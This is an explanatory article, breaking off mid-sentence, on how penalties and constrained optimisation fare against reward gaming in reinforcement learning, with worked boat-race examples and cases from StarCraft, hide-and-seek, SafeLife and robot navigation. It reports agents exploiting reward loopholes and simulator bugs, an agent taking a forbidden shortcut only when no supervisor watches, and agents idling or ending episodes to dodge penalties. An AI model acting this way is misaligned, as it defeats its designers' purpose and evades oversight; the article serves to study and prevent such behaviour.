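# The track record of penalties and constraints against reward gaming in reinforcement learning

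## Reward gaming and the two places to repair it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when the program scores well through behaviour that defeats its designers' purpose. Designers who discover it can change the program's surroundings so that the trick stops working, or they can change what earns or loses reward and what the program may do. Penalties and constraints are the second kind of repair, and their track record matters most when designers can't change the surroundings.

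### The agent, its reward and what the designer wants

Researchers call the learning program an agent and call everything it acts on its environment. The standard mathematical description of the two is the Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test problems from DeepMind, defines it with five parts: a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state and action, and a starting state. At every time step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

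A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so a point now counts for more than a point a hundred steps later. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

That description leaves out what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues therefore add a second function, R*, which scores the behaviour the designer wants and which the agent never observes. R* is the true objective, and R is only a proxy for it where the two differ. The designer can write R* down in a toy problem, but in real applications it is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes to see.

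Designers use proxies because the true objective often gives the agent nothing to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that agents win so rarely that rewarding victory alone teaches them nothing. Entrants in a 2021 competition commonly trained agents on the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards winning.

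The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of winning the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

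Leike and colleagues rebuilt this race on a small grid, where the gap between R and R* is easy to see. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The true objective is the winding number, which is clockwise motion around the track minus anticlockwise motion. An agent that steps back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as one that drives laps, but its winding number stays at about zero. The agent has no information that marks this as cheating. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that, from the agent's point of view, a loophole is simply how the environment works.

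### Changing the environment or changing the objective

The CoastRunners exploit required both a score that rewarded hitting targets and a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been different. A designer with access to the game could therefore have moved the targets or stopped them from reappearing. Such environment-side repair changes the states or the transition rule of the Markov decision process. Objective-side repair would have left the lagoon in place and either changed the reward function R, for instance by rewarding distance along the course or penalizing repeat hits, or forbidden the boat to enter the lagoon. OpenAI proposed only objective-side remedies: imitating human players, adding human feedback, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It presented these as research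 directions and did not report trying any of them on the boat.

The designers of a StarCraft benchmark had a real choice between the two repairs. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each friendly unit, and the game's built-in AI, a hand-written program, commands the enemy. In the simplest reward setting, a win earns +1 and a loss −1. Jakob Foerster, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without intermediate rewards, the reward was rising and the team took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. StarCraft's own AI then took over their units and fought rather competently for them.

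The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues note that the designers could have penalized leaving instead, and that the episode would then have counted as a flawed reward rather than a flawed environment. Their classification therefore depends on which repair the designers happened to choose, and they concede that the line between the two classes is fuzzy.

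The boundary change required no calculation, but a penalty would have had to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of running away. Suppose the agents win a battle with probability p when they fight it themselves and with probability q when they run away and the built-in AI fights it for them. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected returns are 2p − 1 and 2q − 1, so running away returns 2(q − p) more than staying. With any smaller penalty, running away would still have the higher expected return. The gap is widest early in training, when p is close to zero.

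The same benchmark had another exploit. Its default reward counts damage to enemy units, including their shields, and one faction's shields grow back. The agents learned to hold off from killing these units, let the shields recover and damage them again. This exploit and the running away arose under different objectives. Farming shields increases the reward only when damage counts, whereas Foerster places the running away in experiments without such intermediate rewards. This casts doubt on Dharna and colleagues' account, in which the designers patched the shield exploit and the agents then found the way out of bounds. It also makes the two exploits poor evidence that closing one loophole pushed the agents into the next.

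The designers of a hide-and-seek game made both repairs at once. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated physical world of boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. According to Dharna and colleagues, the playing field in early versions had no edge, and the hiders used their head start to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards with it forever, shielded from view. The designers responded by adding boundary walls and a penalty, which Baker and colleagues give as −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

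Accounts differ on how common the exploit was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub, a technology news site that covered the work at the time, reported that the hiders ran endlessly only in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving. It is also unclear which repair stopped the exploit. Baker and colleagues trained agents without walls, and in two of those settings, with one agent on each side, the hiders again ran off using boxes as movable shields. But that comparison varied the walls and the amount of randomness in the game and did not test the effect of changing the penalty.

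A wall makes it impossible for an agent to leave, provided the physics engine enforces it, whereas a penalty only reduces the agent's reward for leaving. Whether the penalty deters the agent depends on how often it applies. Going from seen to hidden is worth 2 points per time step, so five steps out of sight would offset a single penalty of 10, but the gain could never offset a penalty of 10 on every step outside.

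The penalty did not apply to the later exploits in hide-and-seek, because they did not require an agent to leave the play area. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box can grip it and carry it along. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner of the play area at the right angle would pass through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. Only the ramp left the play area, so the hider was not penalized. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for bringing objects outside, which does cover that move. They treated surfing as another stage in the contest, and the hiders countered it by locking the boxes in place.

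One variant of the game gives a direct comparison of training with and without a penalty. Hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build large forts around it. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers deducted 1 point if they stood too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The hiders instead pushed the immobilised seekers into a corner during preparation and boxed them in. This strategy took about 70 billion samples of experience to emerge, compared with half as many without a penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the episode. In that last case, the hiders learned to stay in the middle and push the seekers with a long box. The penalty delayed the unplanned strategy and changed its form, but the strategy appeared in every version. The researchers had not designed the penalty to stop this behaviour, and it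 applied only to where the hiders stood.

### When the environment has to stay as it is

Repairing the environment works only if someone can edit it and the edited version is still the one that matters. People training an agent on a finished commercial game usually can't edit the game because they don't own its code. The second condition often fails too, since an agent that wins an altered game has not shown that it can win the original. StarCraft II was a partial exception because Samvelyan and colleagues, who designed a benchmark based on it, could edit the layer of software between the agents and the game and add modified copies of the game's units. They ask users of the published benchmark not to change the game mechanics or the map files, because results would no longer be comparable.

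Designers cannot patch the transition rule in a physical plant, where it consists of physics and the installed equipment, or in a public setting, where it also includes other people, but they can still change the agent's reward, costs and permissions. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that developers could often correct reward hacking in simple systems during ordinary iterative development, without much harm. That was a reasonable description of games. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise notes that the many recorded examples typically produced benign behaviour. Formal definitions of reward hacking now exist alongside these examples. But when developers respond to a benign failure by editing the simulator, the result reveals little about how well a penalty would have worked alone.

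### Four ways an objective-side repair can end

In the best outcome, the exploit stops and the agent does the task. Peter Whidden's agent for the game Pokémon Red, another case in Dharna and colleagues, earned reward for seeing screens unlike those it had seen before. It got stuck in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, without changing the game, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This was an easy case because the exploit had an obvious cause and changing one number removed it.

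Alternatively, the agent may keep committing violations at some rate. One of Leike and colleagues' grid problems contains a shortcut that carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The policy with the highest return takes the long way round when watched and the shortcut otherwise, so the penalty prevents the violation in only half the episodes.

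An agent can also give up the task. If every route to the goal risks a large penalty, standing still may yield the best return. Leike and colleagues count this as a failure too. Doing nothing is safe in their problems, but an idle agent can score lower on R* than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

Finally, the agent may drop the penalised behaviour and find another exploit. The count of violations would fall to zero, so the penalty would look like a complete success if violations were the only thing recorded. The proxy reward is no more reliable. The StarCraft team saw it rise even though their agents had stopped fighting. Distinguishing this outcome from the first requires a measure of the true objective, or a person who watches what the agent does.

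### Reward gaming and unsafe exploration

Most methods for constraining agents were developed to address unsafe exploration rather than reward gaming. A learning agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of them may wreck the agent or harm bystanders. Amodei and colleagues attribute reward gaming, which they call reward hacking, to a wrong objective that would lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Unsafe exploration can cause harm even when the objective is entirely correct, because of what the agent has not yet learned. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot games its reward if it is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its vision, but explores unsafely if it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.

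Leike and colleagues make the same distinction with their two functions. In their safe-exploration problem, a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island to a goal. R and R* are identical in this problem, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes when it reuses the problem to test language models. The robot also receives its distance from the nearest water as a safety signal, and it must keep that distance above zero even while it is learning. The possible solutions Leike and colleagues list include building the constraint into the learning algorithm and training a fail-safe policy to override dangerous actions. Their discussion of reward gaming mentions neither approach and instead covers ways to infer what the designer meant, learn about rewards from several sources, and settle for a good-enough reward instead of the maximum.

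The distinction affects how far a constraint method's good results carry over to reward gaming. On the island, the designer knows the hazard in advance and can measure it at every step, and the agent gains nothing by falling in the water, so more training tends to help. With reward gaming, the designer usually learns of the exploit only after the agent has found it, and the exploit earns reward, so more training tends to entrench it. Keeping the agent out of the water shows that a method can enforce a stated limit. To prevent gaming, the designer must also have stated the right limit, and the method must enforce it even when breaking it would earn more reward.

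## Penalties with a fixed weight

The simplest objective-side repair is to put a price on the unwanted behaviour. The designer writes a cost function c, which might be 1 whenever a boat hits something and 0 otherwise, and picks a constant weight w. At every step the agent then trains on r − wc instead of on the reward r alone. Over a whole episode it maximizes the expected value of

R − wC

where R is the total reward and C the total cost. The learning algorithm needs no changes, which is much of the appeal. The weight works as an exchange rate: with w = 3, one more collision is worth it to the agent whenever it brings more than 3 extra points.

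### The window of usable weights

In a hypothetical boat race, an agent can behave in three ways. Finishing the course earns 100 points and involves 5 collisions. Looping in a lagoon, much as the CoastRunners boat did, earns 120 points and involves 15 collisions. Idling at the start earns no points and involves no collisions.

With a penalty of weight w, finishing returns 100 − 5w and looping returns 120 − 15w. Finishing beats looping when 100 − 5w > 120 − 15w, which means w > 2. It beats idling when 100 − 5w > 0, which means w < 20. The boat therefore finishes the race only for weights between 2 and 20.

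| Weight | Finishing | Looping | Idling | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 105 | 0 | Looping |
| 5 | 75 | 45 | 0 | Finishing |
| 10 | 50 | −30 | 0 | Finishing |
| 25 | −25 | −255 | 0 | Idling |

When the penalty weight is below the window, the boat keeps looping despite the penalties. Collisions fall from 15 to 5 to 0 as the weight rises, but they reach 0 because the weight is then above the window and the boat never leaves the start.

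If the exploit earns enough reward, no weight works. If looping earned 320 points, for example, finishing would beat looping only at weights above 22 and beat idling only at weights below 20. The boat would loop at every weight up to about 21.3 and idle at higher weights. With these three behaviours, a usable weight exists only if finishing earns more reward per collision than looping does. In the original race, finishing earns 20 points per collision and looping earns 8, so a wide range of weights works.

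A designer can't work out the window from a safety requirement alone. A rule of "no more than 10 collisions per race" rules out looping and permits finishing, but it doesn't specify how many points a collision should subtract. Under that same rule, the window would shrink to between 12 and 20 if looping earned 220 points instead of 120, and the original window would move to between 20 and 200 if the game multiplied all its scores by ten. To calculate the weight, the designer would have to know the reward and cost of every behaviour the agent might learn, including exploits it may not have found yet. Constrained methods avoid this calculation by adjusting the weight during training until the cost meets a stated limit.

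Designers usually have to search for a fixed weight that works. Experiments with simulated pedestrians in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) favoured keeping a collision penalty, although the paper considers dropping it because bumping into people already slows an agent down. Agents reliably reached their destinations with a penalty of around −0.05 per collision, and performed worse when the penalty was larger or smaller.

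### What happened when SafeLife's penalties rose

Sweeps over many weights show whether such a window exists in a more complicated problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a family of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, adding and removing live cells. It earns 3 points for each new live cell in a marked blue square, 1 point for each red cell it removes and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them on its way to the goal.

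This tests side effects more than reward gaming, because the agent earns nothing for trampling the green cells and does it only because it is quicker. As in the boat race, the designer still has to find a penalty that prevents the damage without keeping the agent from its task.

Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty subtracts a fixed weight from the agent's reward for every cell that differs from its starting state, except cells that hold the agent or its goals, and gives it back if the agent restores the cell. They chose not to write a penalty specifically for green cells, which they say would have been trivial, because they wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had listed in advance. Other side-effect penalties share this aim. Some of the failures below therefore come from what the penalty measures, and a better weight could not have fixed them.

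*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, covers sweeps of the penalty weight on three SafeLife tasks. In pattern removal, where agents clear red cells, changing the weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and there was a range where performance and safety were both poor. Side effects fell to near zero only at higher weights, because the agents had stopped doing the task. The sweep found no range of weights that reduced side effects while preserving performance, although such a range exists in theory for the boat race.

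Wainwright and Eckersley's runs on the same kind of task help explain why. These levels contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells. The yellow patterns soon regrow if an agent disturbs them. The percentages below are shares of the maximum possible on each level, averaged over 100 levels. Because yellow growth is random, measured disturbance is about 10 percent even when the agent leaves the yellow patterns alone.

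| Weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

At a weight of 0.5, the agents still did most of the task and did slightly less damage to the green patterns, but they almost wiped out the yellow ones. The penalty was meant to limit interference, but it counted every new yellow cell as a departure from the starting state, so agents lost reward as the spawners produced cells and could regain it by removing them. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, near the limit of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley add that, in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything.

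Performance also collapsed at different weights in the two sets of runs. Agents in the paper still completed 70 percent of the removal task at a weight of 0.5, whereas performance in the Weights & Biases sweep fell at 0.35. Differences in training may explain this, but a designer who copied the weight from one set of runs to the other would have got a very different agent.

The penalty worked better on levels without spawners. At a weight of 1, completion of the removal task fell only from 76 to 70 percent, while damage to green patterns fell from 27 to 19 percent. For pattern creation on static levels, completion fell from 48 to 42 percent and damage from 35 to 21 percent. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this a good trade-off, though they call the safety performance quite poor. Raising the weight to 1.5 cut completion to 49 percent for removal and 26 percent for creation.

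Pattern creation with spawners went worse. Weights & Biases scored the agents by the formula

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent in the sweep scored below that. Agents could get a moderately high reward or low side effects, but never both.

How bad this result is depends on the weights in the scoring formula, which somebody also had to choose. In Wainwright and Eckersley's runs, an unpenalized agent completed 48 percent of this task in an average of 867 steps and did 27 percent of the possible damage to green patterns. Under the formula, its score is about −15. If damage counted for 100 points instead of 200, the same agent would score about +12. Calling the agent "worse than doing nothing" is therefore partly a judgement about how much the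 green cells matter. The agents also never combined high reward with low damage, and that finding does not depend on the formula.

In the navigation task, where the agent only has to reach the exit, no weight produced reliably safe behaviour. Agents could cross either the fragile green region or the robust yellow one, and a safe agent would choose yellow. In the Weights & Biases sweep, larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but it remained substantial, and changing the discount factor made little difference. Wainwright and Eckersley found no safety gain. A weight of just 0.1 cut the share of runs that reached the exit from 64 to 6.7 percent, while damage to green patterns went from 62 to 65 percent. Their agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops at obstacles, so they failed partly because they navigated poorly. Even so, a penalty that counts changed cells doesn't distinguish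 changes that will heal from those that won't, so raising the weight penalizes both more heavily.

### Standing still and ending the episode

Idling in the boat race is attractive because it incurs no penalty. Designers of navigation agents have met the same problem in practice. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), on robots and people moving around each other, includes a hallway wide enough for only one agent. When the collision penalty was too high, agents kept so far from the walls that they would not enter the hallway, although their goal was at the other end. When the penalty was too low, they crashed on purpose. An agent that backs up to let another through loses reward for moving away from its goal and for using energy. A collision ended these losses.

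A fixed penalty at every time step can discourage an agent from doing nothing. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) added such a "living penalty" because the vessel could otherwise have earned a reward of zero by standing still at a safe spot. The penalty was set so that a vessel in open water, perfectly aligned with its path, would receive zero net reward at a chosen slow speed, lose reward below that speed and gain reward above it.

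A per-step penalty, however, makes ending the episode early more attractive. Suppose an agent expects to lose k points on each of T remaining steps, and crashing ends the episode with a one-off penalty of K. Without discounting, crashing is the better choice whenever K < kT. With a discount factor of γ, the per-step penalties the agent avoids by crashing add up to at most k/(1 − γ), or 100k when γ is 0.99. A crash penalty above that limit removes the incentive to crash, but a large crash penalty also kept agents out of the hallway.

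The sign of the rewards alone can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids death, meaning the end of its stream of rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for AIμ, an idealized agent that knows how its environment works and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Death is worth the same as receiving zero reward for ever, so the agent takes any action that brings certain immediate death if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if rewards are never negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which moves the range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, therefore reverses its behaviour. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change which policy is best.

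Learned agents show a similar pattern. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares ways of rewarding an agent for resembling an expert, as judged by a second network. When rewards were always positive, agents prolonged every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well in two environments where completing the task was the only way to end an episode early. In a third, where episodes could also end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate. Agents trained on "neutral" rewards took slightly longer because they completed the task.

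The penalty in SafeLife caused the opposite problem. On levels with spawners, agents incurred large penalties soon after each new episode began, and Wainwright and Eckersley report that this discouraged agents from starting new ones. Agents that left a level would be penalized again on the next, so they had a reason not to reach the exit.

When agents end episodes early to avoid penalties, designers usually add more terms to the reward. The hallway agents in *Imagined Potential Games* received at least 0.01 per step while alive, so they no longer gained anything by crashing. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to correct unsafe commands before they reach a machine. The network received a fixed penalty for each violation, regardless of its size. To prevent what the paper calls "suicide" to avoid future penalties,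 the reward also included a bonus for each step survived and a penalty for ending an episode early through violations. The full reward has five terms, each with a constant to choose.

The extra terms can also be gamed. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tried survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and tested all the agents without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker struggled to learn a basic gait, and when the bonus was too large, the algorithm exploited it and neglected the rest of the reward. Like the penalty, the bonus works only within a range of values, so a designer who adds one to correct a penalty has two weights to tune.

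Agents can also learn inaction in tasks that involve no physical movement. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses agents that lose reward for errors but may abstain. If the losses from errors outweigh the gains from correct actions under the starting policy, abstaining every time scores better. Developers often add a second penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Total abstention incurs only a finite drift penalty, so it still beats the starting policy unless the weight on that penalty exceeds a threshold.

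### When a heavier penalty makes no difference

A weight multiplies the cost function, so it has no effect where the cost is zero. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. The reward penalised collisions with the pillars but not near misses. Longer routes received less reward, so the best policy passes just clear of the pillars, and the trained arm came within 9.6 millimetres of them. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 millimetres to 55, fewer than 10 percent of attempts reached the goal without a collision.

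Raising the collision penalty 25 to 50 times produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Hao succeeded with a different penalty, which applied whenever the arm came within 80 millimetres of a pillar and grew as it got closer. The arm then kept 47.9 millimetres away, and more than 88 percent of attempts succeeded at every pillar size tested, though the paths were about 19 percent longer. Hao could extend the penalty to the space around the pillars because their locations were known in advance.

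### Potential-based shaping

Penalties are one kind of reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to guide learning. Shaping caused problems well before the current literature on reward gaming. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

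*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives an example in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the two steps together lose 2 points, as they did before the bonus.

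Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the distance to the goal falls. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down.

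To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen proves the matching result for single decisions, showing that in any state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

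The same cancellation prevents potential-based shaping from removing an exploit that is already optimal. Suppose the designer of the boat race gives the lagoon a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of zero, with no discounting. The boat loses 50 points when it enters the lagoon and regains them when it leaves or the race ends. Looping still returns 120 points and finishing returns 100, and no choice of potential can close that 20-point gap.

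A bonus in potential form would not have created the bicycle exploit, because the original task gave no reward for riding in circles. In CoastRunners, the game's own score already favoured the lagoon, so potential-based shaping would leave the lagoon optimal. Shaping might still affect what the boat learns first, since the theorem's guarantee concerns optimal policies and agents often stop short of them. A well-chosen potential could get the boat to the finish line sooner, but further training could still lead it to the lagoon.

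A penalty can stop an optimal exploit only by changing which policy is optimal. A penalty per collision can do that because the boat never recovers the lost reward, and Hao deliberately chose a term that isn't potential-based for the same reason. Hao notes that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A penalty strong enough to end the looping therefore doesn't guarantee that the new optimal policy will be to finish the race.

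## Constrained Markov decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer sets the acceptable level of cost, and the training algorithm sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Achiam, Ray and Amodei, 2019), which announced a set of test problems, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

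### The formal problem

Researchers usually take the definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with a limit d. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

When there are several costs, the policy has to keep each one within its limit. No amount of reward makes up for exceeding a limit, and the agent gains nothing by reducing a cost further below its limit. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei consider this a natural form for a safety requirement, because beyond some point a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer.

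Suppose the designer of the boat race sets a limit of 6 expected collisions per race. Finishing earns 100 points with 5 collisions, and looping earns 120 points with 15. A boat that always finishes stays within the limit but has one collision to spare. If it loops in a share q of its races and finishes the rest, its expected number of collisions is

5(1 − q) + 15q = 5 + 10q

which reaches 6 when q = 0.1. The expected score is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 120 = 102 points, and no permitted policy scores higher. The optimal boat finishes nine races out of ten and exploits the lagoon in the tenth, without breaking its constraint.

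An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Altman showed that this no longer holds in general once there are constraints, which is why the best boat has to choose at random. The mixture depends on the limit:

| Limit on expected collisions | Best policy | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always idle | 0 |
| 4 | Finish 80%, idle 20% | 80 |
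| 5 | Always finish | 100 |
| 6 | Finish 90%, loop 10% | 102 |
| 10 | Finish 50%, loop 50% | 110 |
| 15 | Always loop | 120 |

A limit of exactly 5 gives the behaviour the designer wants. To choose it, the designer has to know how many collisions an honest race involves, but not how many points the exploit earns. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the policies in the table unchanged but shift the entire range of usable fixed weights.

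However, a limit on average collisions doesn't help in the case where no fixed weight worked. If looping earned 320 points, the best policy under a limit of 6 would loop in 40 percent of races and idle in the rest, for an average of 128 points. It would never finish a race, because looping would earn more points per collision than finishing.

### Limits on more than the average

These mixtures are possible because careful races offset reckless ones. Other constraints restrict that, and Ray and colleagues list several that researchers have used.

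A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may reach a set threshold. If at most 5 percent of races may involve 10 or more collisions, the boat can loop in only one race out of twenty, for an expected score of 101 points. The designer must choose both the collision threshold and an explicit tolerance for races that reach it.

A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose the worst 10 percent of races may average no more than 6 collisions. If the boat loops in a share q of all races, where q is at most 0.1, that average is 5 + 100q, so the boat can loop in only 1 percent of races. When the same limit applied to the average over all races, the boat could loop in 10 percent of them.

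A per-step constraint limits the expected cost in each state separately, so low costs in some states can't offset high costs in others. A limit of zero would rule out looping, but it would also rule out racing as intended, which involves five collisions, so the boat would have to idle. A higher limit would rule out looping only if some step in the lagoon exceeded it. A long series of low-risk steps could still add up to 15 collisions.

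The strictest limit on the total must hold with probability one, meaning in practically every episode. If no race may exceed 6 collisions, the agent can score only by finishing, even when looping would earn 320 points. This constraint works here, where neither a fixed weight nor a limit on the average can.

The agent needs extra information to obey the constraint. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two safe routes through a hazardous area. The routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing spends too long in the hazard. Its choice there has to depend on how much cost it has already incurred. The paper therefore adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. This budget starts at d and falls with each cost, and a negative value at the end means the agent violated the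 constraint.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming can find the optimal policy. Larger problems need a method that learns from experience, and the most common ones turn the constraint back into a penalty. They combine the reward and the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes L when λ is set to make L as small as possible. Raising λ lowers L without limit for any policy that exceeds the constraint's limit, which rules that policy out. If a policy stays within the limit, its smallest L equals its reward.

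For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent trains on r − λc just as it would with a fixed penalty. In the boat race, with a multiplier of 2, finishing and looping both have a penalized score of 90 (100 − 10 and 120 − 30). Adding λd = 12 gives an L of 102 for both. The highest possible reward within the limit must be 102, because no policy has an L above 102 at this multiplier and a policy within the limit never has a reward above its L.

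The algorithm doesn't know in advance that the right multiplier is 2. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the cost per episode and subtract the limit.
3. Raise the multiplier if the difference is positive and lower it if the difference is negative, but never below zero.
4. Improve the policy on the reward minus the new multiplier times the cost.

With a learning rate α, the third step is

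new λ = max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Take α = 0.1 and suppose, for simplicity, that the boat fully adapts to each new multiplier before the next update.

| Round | λ | Finishing | Looping | Boat's choice | Collisions | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 120 | Looping | 15 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 95.5 | 106.5 | Looping | 15 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 91 | 93 | Looping | 15 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 86.5 | 79.5 | Finishing | 5 | 2.6 |
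| 5 | 2.6 | 87 | 81 | Finishing | 5 | 2.5 |

The multiplier overshoots 2 and then falls by only 0.1 a round, because finishing is just one collision below the limit. When it gets back to about 2, the boat loops again and the multiplier rises by 0.9. From then on, the boat loops in one round out of ten. The average over many rounds is exactly 6 collisions, but no single policy has that average, and the policy in use when training stops may be one that always loops.

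A lower learning rate makes the jumps in λ smaller but delays the correction. With α = 0.01, the boat would loop for 23 rounds instead of 3 before first changing its behaviour. Real agents adapt gradually and usually act with some randomness, so they may not switch this sharply, but they also tend to swing above and below the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian methods aim for a policy that meets the limit once training converges, and earlier policies may exceed it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. At each update, CPO uses recent episodes to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. Among policies close to the current one, it then looks for the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost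 is within the limit. This calculation includes a multiplier, which CPO computes from scratch at each update. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the theoretical version of this update can exceed the limit:

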